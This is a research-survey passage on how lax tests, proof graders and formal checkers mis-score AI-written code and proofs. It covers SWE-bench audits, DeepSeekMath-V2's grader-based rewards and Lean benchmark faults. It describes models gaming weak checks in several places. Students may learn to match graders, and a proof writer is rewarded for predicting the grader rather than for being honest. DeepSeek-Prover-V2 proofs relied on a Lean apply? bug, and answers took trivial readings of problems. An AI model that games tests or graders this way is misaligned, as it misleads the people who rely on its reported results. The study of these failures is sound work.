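Auditing tasks that models fail mostly reveals tests that reject good work. Finding lax tests, which accept bad work, requires examining the repairs that passed. The second audit covered both problems, and its two groups of reviewers differed most on lax tests. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

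In training, tests that accept bad work are usually more dangerous than tests that reject good work, as in the arithmetic experiments, but either kind can distort a comparison between a student and its teacher.

SWE-bench's scoring is lax partly because it runs only the test files that the programmers changed along with their repair. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took passing repairs by three tools and ran every test file in the project. On average, 7.8% of the repairs failed. They also generated new tests to compare each passing repair with the reference repair, and found differences in behaviour in 29.6% of cases. In a sample of 77 repairs that behaved differently, 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing repairs were incorrect, which raised the tools' scores by about 6 points.

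Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked harder and found more. Their method strengthens a task's tests in three steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the reference repair and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference repair.
2. A program traces which nearby lines of code affect the repaired lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for those that no test has yet run.
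3. The model writes repairs that look plausible but are wrong. If one of them passes all the tests so far, the model writes a new test to reject it.

The 30 best systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard produced 11,041 passing repairs. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and lowered the systems' scores by 14.6 points on average. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a sample of 100 rejected repairs, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

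Some of the rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the repair has to pass a database password to another program as text. The reference repair converts the password to text first, but 25 of the models' repairs don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. Maintainers might disagree about whether that is a bug or the user should have added quotation marks. Yu and colleagues also found, by hand, that the new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them. Leaving those tasks out reduces the rejected share to about 15%.

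### What maintainers look for

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, apply a stricter standard than any of these tests. For March 2026 research on how test scores relate to usefulness, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written a change, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it (accept it into the project) and gave a reason if they wouldn't.

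Because maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, the researchers also had them review 47 of the human-written reference repairs. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers would now merge only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 points below test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

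They turned changes down for three main reasons:

- The change didn't really solve the problem, or solved it with new bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch more of the first two, but tests of what a program does can't catch the third, because badly written code can still behave correctly. This makes test scores a less reliable way to rank models. GPT-5 passed the tests on about as many tasks as the Claude models of its time, but its code quality was markedly worse. A student trained only on test results gets no reward for readable code, so it could match its teacher on tests while its code gets harder to maintain.

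The 24 points apply to first drafts. The agents got no comments and no chance to revise, whereas human contributors usually get both. Many of the faults the maintainers named look easy to fix once pointed out. The sample also covers only 95 tasks, and none of the models is recent.

The maintainers also read 31 changes that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found a valid change in only one task. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's first audit may arise because the audit concentrated on hard tasks, and because 27 tasks are too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

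### Bigger programs and later faults

Limited evidence suggests that test scores overstate success more on bigger changes. Reference repairs in SWE-bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, compared with about 17 lines in the maintainers' sample from SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The benchmarks also differ in programming languages and the systems that competed, so the extra two points may be unrelated to size. The comparison does show that a harder benchmark needn't have better tests.

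Long tasks do give weak tests more opportunities to accept faulty code. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examines 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks on which the untrained model typically took 150 steps. Most were near misses. Every pass-to-pass test still passed in 84% of the failed attempts, and the median attempt passed 86% of its target tests. Three target tests chosen at random would have accepted the median failed attempt about 64% of the time, ten tests 22% of the time and thirty tests 1% of the time. Real tests aren't a random selection, because a programmer who forgets about some behaviour is likely to leave out every test for it.

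Faults that take months to appear are even harder to study. None of these projects followed a repair after it was accepted. The tests run right away, and the maintainers read each change once. Neither check would reliably catch a slow memory leak, a security hole that nobody has tried to exploit yet, or a design that makes next year's changes more difficult. Such faults also appear too late to use in training. A proof that the program meets its specification would rule out some of them in advance, but only those that the specification covers.

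### Training models to check repairs

The method in *SWE-ABS* costs only about $5 for each task it strengthens, but it requires a reference repair. A developer whose student model is working on unsolved problems needs a checker that doesn't require one.

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the record of a coding session and judge whether the repair had succeeded. The teacher, GPT-5.5, compared successful and failed sessions on the same request and explained what made the difference. The student first learned to imitate these explanations for 10,390 sessions. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about ten times as many sessions, with a reward whenever its verdict agreed with the tests.

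On unseen requests, the grader's accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after imitation and to 78% after reinforcement learning. A grader that approved everything would also have scored 66%, since that was the share of sessions that were successful. The final grader approved 85% of the successful sessions and 36% of the failed ones, so its $J$ is about 0.49. That would be plenty for training a student if the errors were random, but a grader's errors seldom are. Because success meant passing the tests, the grader has learned to match the test results, even when they are wrong.

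Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to test its own repairs. An agent that misunderstands a request will often write a test that reflects the same misunderstanding, so the researchers made many faulty versions of each repair and rewarded the model for writing tests that caught them. Most of the reward still depended on whether the repair passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

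The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, initially scored 31.9% on 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it hadn't trained on. Imitating a selection of its own earlier sessions raised the score to 35.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 43.0%. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correct repairs, the score reached 39.6%. On a fixed collection of repairs, the share of wrong repairs that the model's tests accepted fell from 30.0% to 12.6%, and the share of correct repairs they accepted rose from 68% to 80%.

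These tests are still far from reliable. Only 41.7% of the repairs they accepted were correct, up from 26.8%. They caught 91% of faults of the kinds used in training but only 74% of wrong repairs written by other models. The model solved nothing on DeepSWE before or after training.

Larger models also have trouble checking their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked their first complete solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. When an agent found no fault, its solution was correct 52% of the time.

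### Students and teachers after test-based training

The clearest comparison between a teacher and a student that went on to learn from tests is Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*. The student was again Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the main teacher was the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After a first round of imitating another model, Kimi K3, the student went through two rounds of the following steps:

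1. A third model plants bugs in working code, and a program confirms that each bug makes some tests fail.
2. The student tries to repair each bug four times. The teacher does the same with the bugs that the student doesn't always repair.
3. Where the student fails all four times and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student imitates the teacher's successful repairs.
4. The student tries again. Where it now succeeds sometimes, but less often than the teacher, it trains on the test results by GRPO.

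The student improved from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, closing a little over a third of the gap to the teacher's 38.5%. The design makes overtaking less likely because the fourth step leaves out every bug that the student already repairs as often as the teacher. This saves effort while the student is catching up, but to overtake the teacher it would need those bugs too, along with bugs that the teacher can't repair.

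*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with a much weaker student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. After imitating successful repairs by two teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, the student solved 57.8%. Reinforcement learning on test results then added 3.6 points. The teachers' immediate successors score 74.0% and 73.8%, though with different tools, so these figures indicate only roughly how far ahead the teachers were.

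The table shows these results alongside one from Luo and colleagues, whose students learned only by imitation. In their method, the student writes a first solution, the teacher checks and corrects it, and the student learns from the corrections that led to success. All figures are percentages of tasks whose tests passed.

| Student | Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
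| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-bench Pro | 27.7 | 31.7 | 38.5 | Imitation, then test results |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | TerminalBench 2.1 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 42.1 | Imitation, then test results |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | Under 10 | 61.4 | 74.0 and 73.8 (successors) | Imitation, then test results |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 72.7 | 83.3 | Imitation of tested corrections |

None of these students overtook its teacher, even on test scores. The SERA student that matched its teacher on Django tasks is still the closest case in software repair, and that result is also based only on test scores.

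A student can appear to overtake its teacher when its score comes from several attempts. The *SWE-Master* student's score rose from 61.4% to 70.8% when it made eight attempts and another model chose the best. Comparing the higher score with a teacher's single attempt would break the rule about equal budgets. The ceiling on retrying also applies to that score, apart from whatever the choosing model adds.

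These results don't make test-based training look much better than careful distillation for a student that is still behind its teacher. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified for another 32-billion-parameter student, trained by imitation alone. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a 27-billion-parameter teacher raised a 9-billion-parameter student from 57.9% to 61.7% without test results. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 59.2%.

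Careless imitation can do harm, however. The same student fell to 54.8% when it copied the teacher's sessions without filtering them for success. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a student of the same size fell from 62.0% to 36.1% on SWE-bench Verified after it copied whole sessions on command-line tasks, even though every session had succeeded. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) also describes a coding student that did not improve through imitation but did improve when frontier models supplied tasks with tests and it learned from the results.

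Tests might still take a student past its teacher. The students in these experiments were small, started far behind their teachers, and in some cases were still improving when training stopped. The model in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* gained 11 points without imitating a stronger model's repairs, which is encouraging. A gain of that size would have put a student that started level with its teacher clearly ahead on tests.

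A student that outscores its teacher on the original tests may still make fewer correct repairs if its lead is small. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests on SWE-bench Verified, the leading system went from 1.4 points ahead of the runner-up to 3.2 points behind it, a change of 4.6 points. A student that leads by less than about 5 points on the original tests could therefore easily be the worse programmer. Its score is further inflated relative to its teacher's if only the student has trained against tests like the original ones, as in the invented example of a student that scored 80 and solved 65. Many teachers have trained on such tests too, which probably makes the real bias smaller, but nobody has measured it by running a student and its teacher through both the original and the strengthened tests.

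## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, but a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists common ways in which language models reach answers by bad reasoning: they assume what they are supposed to prove, add conditions that the problem doesn't contain, cite theorems that don't exist, or test a few small cases and stop. Small cases can mislead badly. For example, the formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, but at $n=40$ it gives 41 × 41.

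Other problems require a proof and have no final answer to compare. Someone must read the argument line by line, because one false claim near the start can ruin a proof even if every later step is valid, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day that verified the argument and made it more readable. Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt, and developers cannot hire mathematicians to check each one, so they train models to grade proofs.

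### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade

The best-documented case is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that both writes and grades proofs, which DeepSeek introduced in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built its first grader in four steps:

1. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, favouring olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof.
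2. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, because its first drafts were short and full of errors.
3. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0.
4. A model learned to grade by reinforcement learning. It read a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then listed the faults it found and gave a score.

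If the experts' score was $s$ and the grader's was $s'$, the grader earned $1-|s'-s|$, provided it used the required format. A grader could therefore earn the full reward even if it misidentified the error. For example, if a proof deserves 0 because of an error in line 12, a grader that gives it 0 by objecting to line 3, which is correct, still earns the full reward.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second grader, called a meta-verifier. Experts scored the first grader's reports, and the second grader was trained on those scores to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the proof's score. The researchers then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating of its report. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the second grader's ratings were also part of the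 reward, some of the rise may come from the first grader learning to write what the second grader rates highly.

### What the proof writer is paid for

The proof writer learned by GRPO, with the grader's score as its reward. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it add a review of its own proof, with a score, and rewarded both parts:

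$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{review}}, \qquad R_{\text{review}} = \big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ equals $s$, which is now the grader's score for the proof. The writer's own score is $s'$, and $m$ is the second grader's rating of the review. Output in the wrong format gets zero reward. The table gives the reward in five cases with $m = 1$.

| Proof | Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
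|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a fault raises the writer's score if the grader noticed the fault, but lowers it by 0.24 if the grader missed it. The scheme therefore trains the writer to predict the grader's verdict, which is the same as honesty only to the extent that the grader is right.

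### Replacing the human graders

Training went in rounds. Each round improved the grader first and then trained a proof writer that started from the grader's parameters. The better writer produced proofs with subtler faults, and these became new exercises for the grader. They also took experts longer to score, so Shao and colleagues automated the scoring:

1. The grader reads each new proof many times, independently.
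2. Whenever a reading reports a fault, the second grader checks the report several times, and the report stands if most of those checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the readings that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1. In unclear cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds this process replaced human scoring entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

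Repeated reading works well against faults that the grader sometimes detects. If a single reading has a 5% chance of catching a fault, 64 independent readings have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. If the grader never detects a kind of fault, the process labels the proof as perfect, and the next grader learns to accept similar proofs.

### Contest results

For each of its hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the proof that its own grader rated highest. It solved five of the six problems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. It earned 73.8% of the points on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. Experts also marked its work on the 60 problems of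 IMO-ProofBench. It beat Google's gold-medal Deep Think system on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half.

The model's own grader marked two other problem sets. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, its scores rose as it revised its proofs. These results are weaker evidence than the experts' marks, particularly the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini, because only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with this line of graders. The experts' marks are high enough to establish that the training worked.

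### Whether the loop can rise above its first labels

DeepSeekMath-V2 had no stronger model to copy, so its nearest equivalent to a teacher was the group of experts who scored the early proofs and reports. Because they graded work rather than writing examples, their own ability to write proofs didn't limit the student. The grading model does limit it, because that model has to maintain the generation-verification gap as the proofs improve.

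A grader can become more accurate than the verdicts it learns from if the errors in those verdicts are random, because random errors partly cancel out. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a different training scheme in *ProofVerifier*. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it once each. The researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. They then had people check samples from 30 types of proof, and threw out 12 types because the models' verdicts were too unreliable. In the remaining types, people agreed with 94.3% of the verdicts.

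A 32-billion-parameter student trained on this material judged 82.4% of proofs correctly on a human-labelled test, ahead of two of its three teachers, GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (74.5%). It could overtake them because unanimity and human audits had made its training labels better than a single model's verdicts. The lead may be partly specific to this test, which used held-out questions from the researchers' own collection. The smallest student, with 8 billion parameters, also beat Gemini there with 76.8%, but on another project's human-graded proofs it scored 75.7% and Gemini scored 82.7%.

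Neither scheme removes mistakes that all the graders share. People can catch such mistakes, so DeepSeek took a risk by going without expert scoring in its last two rounds. The contest marks suggest that this did little harm on olympiad problems, but those problems resemble the ones the experts had originally scored.

### How reliable the graders are

The October 2026 paper *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, compares models with experts on 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers made the solutions by planting errors in correct ones, and experts graded them from 0 to 7. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa:

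$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of solutions that got grade $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two graded independently. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a six-point disagreement counts 36 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

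The table shows results for four models that were given the official solution and marking scheme. Each model's final grade is the most common of 16 grades. A positive bias means the model's grades were too high.

| Grader | Agreement with an expert | Root-mean-square error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.08 either way |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 2.13 | −0.62 |
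| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 2.50 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +1.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 3.05 | +2.15 |

Three of the four were too generous, which is more dangerous for training than being too strict. Without the official solution, agreement was at most 0.53 for any model in the main comparison. A student working on unsolved problems would have to rely on graders that have no official solution. Taking 16 grades instead of one raised agreement by only about 5%, partly because the settings made each model give nearly the same output every time.

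Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model argue for each possible grade and then judge the arguments. Gemini's agreement rose to 0.63 and its bias fell to 0.34 points, but the method requires a reference solution. The test has only six problems, and an official solution with a planted error may be harder to grade than a typical bad proof. None of the four models in the table was trained specifically to grade proofs.

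Special training helps, though not always for the intended reason. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a crude rule graded 65% of the proofs in one popular collection correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule rejected any proof whose problem mentioned a triangle and accepted any other proof that contained a row of three dashes. This worked because models are bad at geometry and the better proof writers in that collection happened to separate their sections with dashes.

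Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen grader on the same collection, and it got better at judging proofs from other contests. Of the proofs it accepted, the share that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested it on solutions to problems with known answers, where half of the solutions had the wrong answer. Of the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. They suspect the grader mostly learned to notice bad proof style, such as missing justifications, rather than bad mathematics.

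### Strict panels and shared blind spots

A developer can also reduce false positives by requiring many verdicts to agree. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, did this with three versions of NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one trained to imitate proofs and gradings by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one trained by reinforcement learning with a reward like DeepSeekMath-V2's. Each version read each proof eight times. For 300 proofs, they compared the verdicts with those of a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

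| Who must accept the proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | $J$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 readings | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| Reward-trained version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 0.23 | 2.9 |
| Imitating version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 0.26 | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 | 17 |

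The last two columns are calculated from the error rates. $J$ is the share of correct proofs accepted minus the share of incorrect proofs accepted. Dividing the first share by the second gives the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct. The unanimous panel has the lowest $J$ but by far the highest factor, so it suits choosing which proof to submit, where one false acceptance ends the search. Training with it as the reward would be slow, because it rejects four out of five correct proofs.

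A unanimous panel can still be wrong. One of the 25 proofs that the strict panel accepted assumed a symmetry the problem doesn't have. A counterexample refutes its conclusion, yet all three versions gave it full marks in all 24 readings. The outside jury caught that error, but the jury can be wrong too. Moshkov and colleagues entered their system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold. The system's own graders and the jury had each given it about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, on which the system earned one point each. The error was small, but both sets of models made it on the problems that the system couldn't solve.

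Better prompts often reduce one kind of error but increase another. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a more careful grading procedure cut false positives on written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false negatives rose and overall agreement with people didn't improve. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), however, a set of specialised prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers gave up on cheap graders because the graders were too inaccurate or favoured certain models' proofs. Such bias matters a good deal when comparing a student with its teacher.

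### Small provers and their teachers

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was DeepSeekMath-V2, with 685 billion. The student first imitated 7,500 of the teacher's proofs, including wrong ones. It then trained with GRPO on grades from a 20-billion-parameter grader, which followed a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The table shows percentage scores on two sets of proof problems and, in the last column, on a set of olympiad problems with final answers.

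| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After imitation and rewards | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| The same student, combining many attempts | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| Teacher | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

In the first row, the untrained student got more than half of the final answers right but earned only a fifth of the marks for proofs. A human reader found obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning, in many of its proofs. Imitation training nearly doubled its score on IMO-ProofBench. Training with rewards then added almost nothing on that benchmark but added 11.6 points on ProofBench.

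In a single attempt, the trained student remained 8 to 18 points behind its teacher. It drew level when it wrote several attempts, summarised them and tried again, which took about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The difference in computing is smaller than the difference in tokens, because the teacher uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and the student only 4 billion. If their single attempts are equally long, the student needed between two and three times the teacher's computing. The teacher could also have combined several attempts, so this result doesn't show the student overtaking its teacher with equal computing.

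The scores are also open to some doubt because Gemini 3 Pro both marked the proofs in the table and wrote the marking schemes used in training. An experienced reader from the team checked a sample and found that the grader was occasionally a little generous, but saw no clear sign that the student had learned to fool it. The one large disagreement was over Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, a geometry problem that the student tried to solve with pages of algebra. Gemini gave the attempt a much higher mark than the human reader, who found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

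The same problem weakens another impressive result. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter student, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, on about 800,000 proofs and gradings by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, along with much other material. The student scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO, exactly the gold threshold. A former IMO gold medallist on the team marked five of the problems. A model marked Problem 2, because the student's long calculation was hard for a person to check, and gave it all 7 points. The student's teacher had also reached the gold standard. On IMO-ProofBench the student scored 72.9, compared with 80.2 for DeepSeekMath-V2, so it came close to much larger models without passing them.

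Imitation and rewards seem to teach different things, which could help a student that gets both. In Moshkov and colleagues' first round of attempts at 30 development problems, an imitation-trained version and a reward-trained version together produced accepted proofs for 18. Both versions succeeded on six, only the reward-trained version on seven, and only the imitation-trained version on five. When given twice as many attempts, the reward-trained version succeeded on only one of those five. Moshkov and colleagues didn't compare either version with the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their results can't show whether the combination had overtaken it.

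### Open Erdős problems

Unlike contest problems, research problems often have neither known solutions nor carefully worded questions. Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on all 700 that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what people found when they read the results.

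Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could judge 200 of them, and the other 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

| Verdict on the 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The checker may have been no worse than a decent contest grader. If it accepted every right answer, it also accepted about 22% of the wrong ones. On a contest where the system was right 80% of the time, only about 5% of the answers accepted by such a checker would be wrong. Here only about 9% of the answers were right, so wrong answers outnumbered right ones even among those accepted. A student has the same problem on questions its teacher can't solve, where right answers are rare.

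The 50 answers to unintended questions are a problem of coverage. Most arose because Aletheia hadn't seen the site's conventions and interpreted a technical term in another valid sense, often one that made the problem trivial. In other cases the site had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős had misstated it. If a developer had used the checker's verdicts as a reward, a student would have earned almost four times as many rewards for correct answers to the wrong question as for correct answers to the right one. The student could also exploit the easiest reading of a problem again and again on different problems, whereas a gap in the tests for one short program is useful only on that program. A proof checker such as Lean wouldn't remove this fault, since it can't check whether a statement is the one Erdős meant.

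Of the 13 answers to intended questions, five were already published solutions and three were rediscoveries. The other five seemed new, though three settled only part of a problem, and the experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took the experts longer than checking the mathematics. They had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they found earlier solutions.

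Checkers have improved since. *QED* (2026) describes a separate system for research problems, in which a checker based on GPT-5.5 read 214 candidate proofs from 18 projects and accepted 17. Experts in each field then accepted all 17. With so small a sample, the true share of wrong proofs among those the checker accepts could still be around 16%, but that would be far below Aletheia's 68.5%. Such a strict checker presumably also rejects some correct proofs, which matters less to a mathematician looking for one solution than to a student model that needs frequent rewards.

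*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids the problem of unreliable readers by accepting only formal proofs, so no mathematician has to read the failed attempts. It gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty. Only the newest model solved any, and 63 of the problems remain open. At a success rate of about 3% per attempt, a solution costs roughly $10,000.

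## Proofs checked by machine

A program can check a formal proof in place of a human reader. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and the rules of logic. This gives a student model a nearly exact check, which works just as well on theorems that the teacher can't prove. But the check covers only the formal statement, and many of the remaining errors are made in writing that statement.

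### What Lean's kernel checks

People who write Lean proofs rarely spell out every logical step. They use tactics, commands such as `simp` (simplify) that find the steps and assemble them into a complete proof. A small program, the kernel, then checks the result. A bug in a tactic usually does little harm, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. Most people writing Lean proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems.

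The theorem below has a valid proof but a faulty statement. It concerns an infinite sequence `W` that uses two letters and repeats every `N` places, where `N` is meant to be the shortest period. The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ¬ means "not".

```
theorem all_letters_equal (W : ℤ → Bool) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (repeats  : ∀ x : ℤ, W (x + N) = W x)
    (shortest : ∀ m : ℕ, m < N → ¬ ∀ x : ℤ, W (x + m) = W x) :
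    ∀ x y : ℤ, W x = W y :=
  (shortest 0 hN (by simp)).elim
```

A mathematician would read this as a claim that all the letters in such a sequence are the same, which is false, since *ababab*… has a shortest period of 2. The proof works because the line `shortest` excludes every period `m` below `N`, and `m` can be 0 because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include it. Every sequence matches itself when shifted by zero places, so no sequence satisfies that line, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Requiring `m` to be positive would repair the statement, and the proof would then fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the mistake that this example simplifies, which made an olympiad problem trivial in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of formal combinatorics problems.

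| Error | Example | Does the kernel catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | The proof cancels a factor that may be zero | Yes |
| The original problem is wrong | A benchmark problem swaps two variables in the solution of an equation | No |
| The formal statement leaves something out | An olympiad problem also asks when the two sides are equal, and the Lean version drops that part | No |
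| The formal statement means something else | The "shortest period" above | No |
| The file assumes what it should prove | An axiom states the theorem | No, but Lean can list the axioms behind a proof |
| Other software reports a success that the kernel never confirmed | The `apply?` bug | No |
| Nobody finds a proof | The theorem is true but hard | No, since a failed attempt doesn't refute the theorem |

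The Lean tactic `apply?` searches for a known theorem to finish a step. Before Lean 4.20.0, a proof that used it could appear to succeed although the kernel had never checked the theorem. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Three cases are too few to tell whether the model had learned to exploit the bug or did so by chance. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that treats proof checkers as impossible to trick. That is nearly true of the kernel, but less so of the software around it.

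Careful developers therefore check more than whether Lean initially accepts a proof. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) counts a problem as solved only if the theorem's statement is unchanged and the proof contains no placeholders and relies on no axioms beyond three standard ones.

### An audit of five formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faults in five popular collections of formal problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. In 398 cases the checks proved the fault, for instance by finding numbers for which the theorem is false.

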